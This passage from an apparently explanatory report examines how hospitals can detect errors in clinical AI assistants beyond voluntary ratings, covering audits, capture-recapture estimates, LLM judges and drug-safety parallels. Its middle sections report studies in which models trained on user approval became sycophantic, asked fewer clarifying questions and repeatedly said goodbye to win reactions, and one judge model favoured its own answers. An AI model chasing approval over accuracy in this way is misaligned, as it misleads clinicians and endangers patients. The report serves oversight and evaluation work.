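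Other language models played the users in that study, and the researchers designed some of them to be easy to exploit, so the study shows what can happen but not how often. The booking case has a clinical parallel, because a doctor usually cannot see that a search of the record has failed. If doctors give a 3 to "I could not find the potassium result" and an 8 to a fluent summary that doesn't mention potassium, training on those scores will make the assistant less likely to report failed searches.

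Later work has tested real people. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues trained two versions of a shopping adviser. One learned from simulated ratings given straight after the conversation, the other from simulated ratings given after the user had learned something about how the purchase turned out. Then 200 people used the advisers:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
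|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the purchase (–1 to 1) | –0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers' regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Judged only by the immediate ratings, the two advisers would have seemed equally good. For the first adviser, immediate satisfaction did not correlate significantly with how useful the purchase was. A shopper learns within minutes whether a television has the right resolution, but a clinician may never learn whether a dose was right. Ratings collected after the outcome is known would therefore suit questions with a quick answer, such as whether a test result matched the assistant's summary, far better than questions about long-term treatment.

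Han and colleagues' result is the only one of these from a live product. They optimised Meta's chatbot for Love Reactions alongside helpfulness and safety, and tried each version on at least a million prompts. The version with the most weight on Love received 28% more hearts than the baseline, up from about 0.10% to 0.13% of responses. Its helpfulness score, from a reward model that had learned from trained annotators, fell by 16%. It also wrote "bye" in 2.8% of responses, up from 0.7%, and in one test repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. It said goodbye more because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation.

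Both versions that had learned from Love Reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, a less obvious change that would matter more in a hospital. When a clinician's question has two meanings, the safe response is often to ask which one they intended. A busy user may give that response a low score because it delays the answer.

Human ratings may not be the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after every stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was present before the developers used any preference data, and preference training increased it in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These were small models with published training recipes, so the result does not show how training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from live users would affect a model.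 But a vendor can't assume that a model is free of sycophancy just because nobody trained it on scores.

Raters' preference for agreeable answers also varies between datasets. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers in three large datasets. The margin in favour of the more agreeable answer was 10.6 percentage points in one, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in a third, for which people in five countries compared answers. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in the third dataset slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Ratings seem to depend a great deal on who gives them and what the form asks them to judge.

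Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, since someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that matches it. They have not tested this, but clinicians who score a medical assistant are rating answers to their own questions. Sycophancy is only part of the problem. A doctor who asks "the usual dose is fine here, isn't it?" invites agreement, but the doctor in the invented case expressed no opinion, so an assistant with no tendency to flatter could give the same wrong dose and earn the same 9.

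### Predicting a rejection before there is an answer

Unell and colleagues predicted rejections with a logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The possible inputs were the question's text (converted into numbers), the user's role, the department, the length of the patient's record and which of two models would answer. The team fitted the formula to the first eight weeks of ratings, used the next four to choose the best combination of inputs, and tested it on the last 19, retraining it every week.

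Its 72% success at ranking a rejected question above an accepted one is usually written as an AUROC of 0.719, with 0.5 for guessing. Versions with less information did worse:

| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Question text, role, department and model | 0.719 |
| Role, department and model | 0.715 |
| Department only | 0.661 |
| Role only | 0.625 |
| Question text only | 0.618 |
| Model only | 0.578 |
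| GPT-4.1 as an LLM judge, with or without context | 0.52 to 0.53 |

The 95% confidence interval for the best version runs from 0.670 to 0.767, so its lead over some alternatives is uncertain. More surprisingly, the second row shows that the words of the question added almost nothing when the predictor already had data on who was asking, from where and which model would answer. A few hundred ratings may have been too few for the software to learn from the text.

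The predictor measures displeasure rather than error because its training labels are clicks. It also runs before the assistant answers, so its prediction can't reflect whether that particular answer is wrong. It may pick up errors indirectly, for instance if one department's records are hard to search and its staff complain. But a department whose staff don't notice errors will look safe. When the doctor in the invented case approves the wrong dose, training on that approval lowers the predictor's risk estimate for dosing questions from that department.

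The hospital can choose how readily the predictor raises a flag. Unell and colleagues report positive predictive value as precision and sensitivity as recall. The last column follows from their counts for the 427 test questions, of which users had rejected 168:

| Questions flagged | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | Rejection rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 88% | 13% | 36% |
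| 135 | 59% | 48% | 30% |
| 263 | 52% | 82% | 18% |
| 346 | 46% | 94% | 12% |
| 415 | 40% | 99% | 8% |

Unell and colleagues suggest using the strictest setting to withhold answers and the most sensitive one to trigger extra checks. The most sensitive setting catches 99% of the questions that would end in rejection, which make up 39% of all questions. But it flags 97% of all questions, so a hospital able to check that many answers may as well check them all.

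Withholding answers has worse problems. At the strictest setting, the rejection rate falls from 39% to 36%, and at the middle setting it falls to 18%, but the remaining answers are no better. A manager who tracks rejections would think the assistant had improved, when it had only stopped answering the people who complain. Because the predictor relies so heavily on department and role, the refusals would fall on particular groups. The case managers' department had rejected 65% of its answers and one cardiovascular department only 4%, so the case managers' department would lose its answers while the cardiovascular department kept receiving them, including those with errors.

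The predictor's positive predictive value of 88% would probably fall in live use as well. The test covered only questions that somebody rated, and users may reject a much smaller share of answers to unrated questions. If users would reject 5% of all answers, and the predictor flagged rejected and accepted questions at the same rates as in the test, the value would fall to 37%. Users would then have accepted nearly two thirds of the withheld answers. The hospital would not find out, because users cannot rate answers they never see. To check the predictor, the hospital would have to let a random share of flagged questions through and have experts review the answers.

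With lower stakes, developers could use the predictor to choose which users to interview about their needs, or which questions to send to a stronger model. These uses fit what it measures, because a mistaken flag does little harm and neither use requires assuming that an unflagged answer is correct.

### The argument for training on scores

The strongest reason to use scores is that they come from real questions. Paid annotators follow a developer's guidelines and are not treating a patient. Han and colleagues argue that these annotators may not share users' priorities, and their results suggest that user feedback is at least a consistent signal. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's average prediction on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love Reactions once people used each version. A vendor with a similar model could predict whether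 clinicians would like a new version before releasing it.

Users can also point out faults that a model misses. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to improve flawed answers with and without users' written feedback. On real conversations, a large model resolved the user's complaint 89% of the time with the feedback and 70% without it. A small model did so 53% of the time with the feedback and 26% without it. When only the answer written with feedback fixed the fault, an LLM judge preferred it 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Replacing users with an LLM judge could therefore discard the corrections that matter most. However, the results on real conversations were graded automatically, and the grades agreed only modestly with human reviewers. The feedback also consisted of written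 comments, which give much more information than a score.

Using such feedback to improve models has proved harder. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that training on feedback from conversations improved results on one standard test but not on a more difficult one.

Training on a hospital's own ratings could also fit a model to local needs. The department was a useful input to Unell and colleagues' predictor, which suggests that an oncology clinic and a bed-management team want different things from a summary. But at about 37 ratings a week, their medical centre would need some 52 years to collect 100,000, the number at which unpaired labels became nearly as good as pairs in Han and colleagues' test. A vendor could reach that number sooner by pooling ratings from many hospitals, but this would blur the local differences. For a single hospital, letting each department choose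 its preferred format in the settings would be quicker than training a model to predict it.

### Keeping approval from overruling accuracy

The most direct safeguard is to train on accuracy separately, with labels from audits. Adding the two rewards together is risky because a large enough gain in satisfaction can offset more errors. In the toy case, the confident style scores 1.88 points higher but has an error rate 8 percentage points higher. The penalty for each audited error would have to exceed 23.5 points (1.88 ÷ 0.08) for training to favor the cautious style. Even with a penalty of 10 points, the full length of the scale, training would still favor the confident style.

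It is safer to reward high ratings only when the answer is accurate. Han and colleagues propose a similar rule for their goodbye problem, rewarding Love only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making sycophancy worse, but it depends on a reliable detector of unwarranted agreement. An automatic detector of medical errors would also need to be reliable, because training would favour whichever errors it missed.

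A second safeguard is to use scores only for style, such as length, layout and the order of information. Users can judge these, but changing style can also change accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that tuning models for warmth raised the rate of incorrect answers by about 7.6 percentage points, and by about 11 points when the prompt included a user's belief. Shorter answers could also do harm by leaving out the warning about kidney function. The safest method is to use scores to choose between layouts of the same checked content.

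Developers can also clean the ratings before using them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking which kinds of claims get higher ratings when the model agrees with the user, then reweighting the data so that it does not encourage agreement where users most need correction. In a hospital, that would mean looking separately at questions in which the clinician proposes a diagnosis or dose. Developers should also remove high scores from answers that a pharmacist has found to be wrong, and never use a 9 marked "I did not check" as a label for accuracy.

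Finally, a new version should have to pass a release test that no satisfaction score can override. Experts would judge answers from the old and new versions against the evidence and the patients' records, without knowing which version produced each answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong answers from 2% to 10%, they would need to review about 135 answers from each version. Detecting the partial shift in the toy case, from 6% to 8.9%, would take about 1,250 from each.

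## Finding errors without waiting for a score

In the example with 10,000 answers, low scores reveal about 2 of the 300 errors. A hospital that wants to find more of them, or to know how many there are, has to choose which answers experts will read rather than rely on low scores to select them.

### A random audit, step by step

A random audit starts from a list of every answer in the log, scored or not. The list should include answers to follow-up and repeated questions, since people sometimes repeat a question because the first answer was wrong. Unell and colleagues dropped questions that the same user repeated within an hour, which is sensible when training a predictor but not when auditing for errors. Software then picks answers from the list at random. Drawing 25 a month is better than 300 at once, because the sample then covers model updates and new staff.

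Two reviewers judge each answer separately, without seeing its score or comment. They need the sources the assistant cited and the patient's record as it stood when the assistant answered, since a later note can make a correct answer look wrong. Before reading the answer, they should write down what a good one must contain, so that they notice omissions.

The reviewers also grade the harm each error could cause. Shah and colleagues publish a five-level scale for ChatEHR's automated checks: no harm, mild, moderate, severe and death. Mild harm includes extra monitoring or a longer stay, so an audit of clinically significant errors could count those graded mild or worse. The hospital should choose the cut-off before anyone sees the results.

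Agreement between the reviewers is easy to overstate. Suppose that among 300 answers, both reviewers flag the same 6 as containing an error, and each flags 6 more that the other passed. They agree on 288 answers, or 96%, but two people who each flagged 12 answers at random would agree on about 92%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, is 0.48 here.

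Real reviewers have the same difficulty. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), three clinicians checked each of 13,290 statements from hospital summaries against the patients' records. Agreement was 88.5% for single claims from AI-written summaries, but 34% for those that at least one clinician had marked "not supported". Some of that drop is unavoidable, because the smaller group excludes every claim that all three accepted, but it shows that one reviewer's verdict of "error" does little to establish that a claim is wrong.

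When a vote did not settle a label, Chung's team asked two more physicians, and a third joined the discussion if those two disagreed. A hospital can send disputed answers to one senior reviewer who doesn't know which reviewer gave which judgment. If the senior reviewer upholds 3 of the 12 disputed errors above, the audit's total is 9 errors in 300 answers.

### What 460 reviews would show

Suppose those 300 answers came from the 9,840 that nobody rated, and the hospital also reviews all 160 rated answers and finds 5 errors there. Each unrated answer in the sample represents 32.8 answers (9,840 ÷ 300), so the estimate is:

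**5 + 9 × 32.8 = 300 errors**

The 95% interval for 9 errors in 300 answers runs from 1.6% to 5.6%, which puts the total number of errors between about 160 and 560. The hospital would need about four times as many reviews to halve the width of that interval.

The audit also provides an estimate of the scores' sensitivity, the share of errors that users flagged. They flagged 2 of an estimated 300 errors, or 0.7%. Even if the true total were 160, the share would be only 1.25%.

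At an assumed 15 minutes per review, two reviewers would need 230 hours in total for the 460 answers, plus about 5 hours for disputes. At $120 an hour, the physician salary that Shah and colleagues use, the review would cost about $28,000. Fifteen minutes is realistic for short answers, since participants in the Scout trial took about 10 minutes to complete a task from the chart without AI. Summaries take longer. Chung's clinicians spent 1,618 hours in total, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement, so a summary with 30 statements would take each reviewer more than an hour.

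A hospital that only wants to know the assistant's error rate could review a sample of 300 answers from the whole log in about 150 hours. Reviewing every rated answer is worthwhile only if the hospital wants to know what its scores mean.

Reviewers miss errors too. If they missed a fifth of the errors, the true total would be about 375 rather than 300. The hospital can measure how often reviewers miss errors by planting known ones in a few of the answers.

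### Using scores to choose what to read

In the example, 2 of the 5 errors among the rated answers had low scores and 3 had high ones, so raters missed 60%. Only checking high-scored answers would reveal those 3. Five errors are too few for a firm conclusion, because the 95% interval for the share that raters catch runs from 12% to 77%. After 100,000 answers, with about 50 errors among the rated ones, the interval would narrow to between 28% and 54%.

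Scores can also guide which answers to review, provided the analyst weights the results. Suppose the hospital collects 300 low-scored answers over many months and reviews them along with 300 unrated ones. It would find about 33 errors among the low-scored answers and 9 among the unrated. Pooling them gives an error rate of 7%, more than twice the true rate, because low-scored answers make up half of the sample but less than 0.2% of the log. The analyst should instead weight the error rate in each group, or stratum, by the number of answers that group has in the log, which brings the estimate back to about 3%.

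Stratifying by score alone helps little, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from unscored answers. The user's role, the department and the model are more promising strata because the log records them for every answer. They helped Unell and colleagues predict rejections, and may also separate riskier answers from safer ones. Even if they don't, the weights keep the estimate unbiased.

### Estimating the total from two detectors

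Capture-recapture estimates a total from two incomplete searches. Ecologists use it to count fish: they mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in the next. For errors, the two catches could be users' error reports and an automatic checker's flags, once clinicians have confirmed which of them are real:

**estimated errors = (found by users × found by the checker) ÷ found by both**

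If users report 30 real errors, the checker finds 40, and 4 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 300 errors. The checker found 4 of the users' 30, so it seems to catch about 13% of errors, and the 40 it found are about 13% of 300.

This works only if the second detector is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first one found it. Suppose 100 of the 300 errors are contradictions and 200 are omissions that neither detector notices. Users again find 30 errors and the checker finds 40, but all of these are among the 100 contradictions, so about 12 are found by both. The formula then gives a total of 100 errors and misses the 200 omissions.

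Dependence can also raise the estimate. If the software shows the checker's warnings to users, they may not bother to report the same errors. If that reduced the overlap to 2, the estimate would be 600.

Optional scores are a poor choice of detector because they flag so few errors. If they flag only 2, a checker that catches 40% of errors has a 36% chance of missing both, and the formula would then divide by zero. When both detectors are more likely to catch obvious errors, the hospital should treat the estimated total as a minimum.

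### Real-POCQi: expert judgement of real questions

An audit of one hospital's tool can't show whether another tool would do better. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with the general-purpose models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its question set, Real-POCQi, contains 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties sent to OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. A language model lightly reworded each question to remove identifying details.

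The graders were 149 practising US physicians, who judged questions from their own specialties. They saw two answers side by side in identical formatting, without the tools' names, and chose the better one on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. About two thirds of the physicians saw the answers without citations, and the main analysis uses their ratings. In total, the physicians made 1,156 comparisons.

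The main result is a win difference, the percentage of comparisons a tool won minus the percentage it lost:

| Tool | Win difference for accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 |

OpenEvidence also came first on the other four qualities. Length probably explains part of GPT-5.5's result, because its answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons. When its answer was longer, its win difference for accuracy was +2.1. Longer answers may be better, but physicians may also mistake detail for accuracy.

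Agreement between physicians was modest. Pairs who judged the same two answers came within one point of each other on the five-point scale about 75% of the time. That is a lenient test, because a rating of "about equal" is within one point of three of the five options. Weighted kappa was 0.23 to 0.38 for four of the qualities and 0.09 for verifiability. Most researchers would call the higher values fair at best, though Feng and colleagues call them "moderate to high".

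OpenEvidence supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians, but none of the authors is affiliated with the company. They fixed the analysis plan in advance, the statistician didn't know which tool was which, and the questions, answers and ratings are public. These precautions make a biased analysis unlikely, but OpenEvidence still had the advantage of being tested on questions from its own users. On questions from HealthBench, its win difference for accuracy fell to 14.1 points. Feng and colleagues also discuss a study in which general models beat clinical tools on questions from an institution's ChatGPT system, so in both studies the winner was the kind of tool whose users had supplied the questions.

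The graders may not be typical either. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.8% responded, close to the share of answers rated in a hospital log.

Real-POCQi does not give an error rate. A win means that one answer seemed better, but both could have been wrong, and a median of 127 seconds per comparison left little time to look anything up. A hospital could use the same design, with real questions, hidden names and matched specialists, and also ask the specialists whether each answer contains an error that could change a patient's care.

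### Automatic checks

Automatic checks cost much less than expert reviews. If each check costs $0.16, the same as an average ChatEHR query, a hospital could check all 10,000 answers for $1,600, the price of about 53 expert reviews. Most automatic checks use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers.

Feng and colleagues also had the three general-purpose models judge the comparisons. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which tool was best, but not about the order of the rest. The average rank correlation with the physicians (1 would mean an identical order) was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude, −0.20 for GPT-5.5 and −0.07 for the three judges combined. GPT-5.5 tended to favour its own answers. Correlations based on four tools are crude, but a hospital should clearly not let a model grade its own answers.

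AI judges are especially weak at detecting omissions. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* tested how well three models could distinguish complete answers to patients' questions from incomplete ones. Given one of each, the models ranked the complete answer higher 49% to 66% of the time (chance is 50%). Even if clinicians had used the models to choose which answers to read, they would have had to read at least 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

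Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same omission in only 24.6% of cases, and in 30.2% their reasons had nothing in common. For one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's reason was missing advice on when to stop and seek care. A hospital that counted only verdicts would record agreement, and a developer who followed the judge's reasons would not fix the omission the clinician found. The test also has weaknesses, because GPT-4.1 did part of the grading used in place of clinicians' verdicts, and another model compared the reasons.

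Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in clinical notes. They made pairs of notes that differed by a single error and tested eight judge designs. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote helped little. Having the model list the facts in the consultation and then look for each one in the note did help, and a human reviewer can work in much the same way.

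The lead author works at a company, Composo, but the results are hardly an advertisement, as both versions of the improved method missed most omissions. The following table applies their detection rates to the 10,000 answers, on the generous assumptions that all 300 errors are omissions and that the rates carry over:

| Method | Omissions found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Separate check of each fact | 74 | 262 |
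| One prompt that lists and checks the facts | 111 | 601 |

Both find far more than the 2 errors that low scores catch. But Fox and colleagues found that the settings from their test did not carry over to notes from commercial products, so a hospital would have to adjust them using its own data.

Another approach ranks possible omissions for a clinician to judge. *OmitEHR* (2026) reports that two clinicians reviewed its top ten candidates for each of 25 AI-written hospital summaries. At least one clinician considered 141 of the 250 candidates important, but both considered only 71 important. The counts were lower for an LLM judge's candidates, at 83 and 17. The clinicians' low agreement is a reason for hospitals to write down which facts each kind of summary must include before they start counting omissions.

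Checking what an answer does contain is easier. VeriFact breaks a text into statements, searches the patient's record for up to 50 facts relevant to each, and uses a language model to classify whether those facts support the statement. For sentences from AI-written summaries, it matched the clinicians' final labels 92.7% of the time, compared with 84.7% agreement between individual clinicians. Because most statements in such summaries are true, a checker can score well on this measure and still miss many false ones. Chung and colleagues also note that VeriFact can't detect omissions and relies on everything in the record being correct, including mistakes copied from old notes.

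The Scout team checked a similar system by hand on 187 claims from five outputs. The system had passed 170 of them, all correctly. By the rule of three, the share of false claims among those it passes could still be almost 2%. The chart supported 11 of the 17 claims it flagged, and 2 of the other 6 were true but lacked a proper citation. Gao and colleagues reasonably conclude that such systems can serve as screening tools, with people confirming the flags.

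None of these record checks would reliably catch the wrong anticoagulant dose, because the right dose is in a guideline, not in the patient's record. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that checks answers against guideline text and corrects them. It reduced 284 confirmed hallucinations to 32 final answers with a real error, or 1.7% of all answers. But no more than about half of the claims it rejected were false, and two independent checkers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.505). Most of the disputed claims slightly misstated a threshold or the group of patients it applied to. The wrong dose is this type of error, and a checker would need the patient's kidney function as well as the guideline to catch it.

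An imperfect checker's flags are still useful for stratifying the sample that experts review. Suppose the one-prompt method in the table flags 712 answers, and experts review 100 flagged answers and 200 unflagged ones. They would find about 20 errors, compared with 9 in a simple random sample of 300, and the weighted estimate of the error rate would be about as precise as the estimate from the random sample. Reviewing some unflagged answers is essential because they contain most of the errors.

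*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends first testing a judge in silent mode, where it grades real cases but clinicians don't see the verdicts. It also recommends revalidating the judge from time to time. Otherwise, an update to the judge could look like a change in the assistant.

### What users do after reading an answer

The log also records behaviour, which costs users nothing and covers nearly every answer. Each trace has several possible explanations:

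| Trace | Possible sign of | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The user edits a draft | A false statement | Personal style, or news from the bedside |
| The user leaves a draft unchanged | A correct draft | Nobody read it closely |
| The user asks again | A wrong or incomplete answer | New results, or curiosity |
| The user stops using the tool | Lost trust | A new rotation, slow responses or a finished project |
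| The user opens a source | Doubt about a claim | Routine checking |

Edits are a poor guide to accuracy, as the NYU Langone summaries showed. Repeated questions are just as ambiguous. Yeh and colleagues found that 26.5% of Scout tasks reused the wording of a task from another patient's record, and another 19% came from saved prompts. An analyst should therefore treat a repeated question as a possible sign of an error only if the same user asks it again about the same patient within a short time.

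Abandonment is even harder to interpret. Of Scout's 527 most intensive users, 64 were active on only one day. They may have given up, or they may have finished a batch of charts. About three quarters of ChatEHR sessions consist of a single question, and users could be stopping there because they are satisfied or because they are disappointed.

A hospital can test whether a trace is associated with errors by auditing the answers where it appears. If reviewers find errors in 15% of answers that a user immediately followed with a similar question, and in 3% of random answers, the hospital should sample answers followed by similar questions as a separate group in its audits.

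Shah and colleagues suggest tracking how often users open the source documents, because people may check less as they get used to a tool. A falling rate would be a sign to the hospital that users are likely to catch fewer errors, though it would not identify any.

### How Stanford and Duke combine these methods

Stanford monitors whether ChatEHR runs properly, whether its output is accurate, and how people use it. For automated jobs with a fixed task, such as screening patients for transfer, the team keeps test cases with answers that clinicians have agreed on and reruns them whenever a model changes. It also periodically re-extracts some of the same patients' data, which can reveal retrieval faults that weren't caused by a model change.

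Open-ended questions have no such answer key. About 5% of ChatEHR users give feedback, so the team also runs an automated check on a 10% sample of conversations. This check produced the counts of hallucinations and inaccuracies given earlier, and half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim. The sample doesn't depend on who chooses to rate, but people still have to confirm the errors that the check flags.

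Duke asks for more evidence as more people use a saved prompt, which it calls a SmartTask:

| Users | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 1 | The user checks every output |
| About 1 to 5 | More than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance in at least 5 cases |
| About 6 to 20 | At least 30 evaluated runs, with safety added |
| Everyone eligible | Continuing fact-checks, consistency checks and LLM judging |

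The early thresholds are low. With five cases, "more than 85%" requires all five to succeed, and a task that fails 30% of the time would pass 17% of the time. Thirty runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. By August 2026, users had saved 752 SmartTasks, and only two had completed approval for use by everyone.

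Even a small planned review can lead to useful fixes, however. After clinicians caught the dose errors in Scout's discharge-summary task, the team told the model to copy medication details word for word and never calculate a dose. It later added that rule to Scout's general instructions, so errors that a few reviewers found in one task led to a safeguard for every user. In the Scout pilot, by comparison, users rated 277 of 6,641 answers, and 60 of those ratings were a 1 or 2 out of 5. The ratings were useful as complaints, but they couldn't show how many of the other answers were wrong.

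Neither hospital appears to have published an error rate based on clinicians' review of a random sample of live answers. Both have much of what such a review needs, including complete logs, harm scales and expert reviewers.

### What drug safety learned about voluntary reports

Drug regulators have relied on voluntary reports for decades, and researchers have measured how many adverse drug reactions go unreported by comparing those reports with more thorough searches. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. The Swedish record review described earlier found that almost the same share of hospital harms went unreported.

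Multiplying reports by a standard factor is an unreliable way to estimate the number of errors. Ten reports mean about 56 errors if 18% of errors lead to a report, but 500 if only 2% do. The reporting rate can also change suddenly. An email warning staff about a wrong dose might double the number of reports in a week even if the assistant made no more errors than usual.

Drug safety researchers use voluntary reports mainly to discover unexpected problems, and use other studies to find out how common those problems are. A hospital can likewise use scores to discover errors and audits to find out how often they occur.

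### A minimum plan for a small hospital

The plan below is for a hospital whose assistant gives 24,000 answers a year. It assumes that each review takes 15 minutes, that reviewers' time costs $120 an hour, that clinicians rate 1.6% of answers and, to be cautious, that a third of the scores are low.

| Part | Work per year | Cost | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every low score and harm report, with harm reports read the same day | About 130 answers, 33 hours | $3,900 | Whether to warn a patient's clinicians or suspend a feature |
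| Audit 25 random answers a month with two reviewers | 300 answers, 153 hours | $18,400 | Whether to keep, restrict or drop the tool, and what to say about its accuracy |
| Ask 50 test questions after each model update | Two updates, 25 hours | $3,000 | Whether to accept the update |
| Review failed searches, repeated questions and opened sources each month | 24 hours | $2,900 | Whether to repair the search or retrain users |

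The total is about 235 hours and $28,000 a year. If that is too much, the second auditor can read only the answers that the first one flagged and a random fifth of the rest. This cuts the audit to about 90 hours and still gives a rough idea of what a single reviewer misses. Automatically checking every answer would add around $3,800 at ChatEHR's cost per query, plus the time to confirm the flags. This check can wait until the audit has produced enough confirmed errors to test it on.

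The hospital should decide in advance what result would make it act. For example, it could restrict the tool if reviewers find clinically significant errors in 6 or more of the 75 answers they audit in a quarter. If the true error rate were 3%, reviewers would find that many by chance in about 2.5% of quarters. If the rate had risen to 10%, the hospital would have a 77% chance of detecting the increase within one quarter.

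The audit could easily miss a narrow but dangerous fault. If cut-off guidelines led to 30 wrong doses in a year, 300 random reviews would have only a 31% chance of including at least one. The 50 test questions should therefore cover the topics where errors would be most dangerous to the hospital's patients, including anticoagulant doses for patients with failing kidneys.
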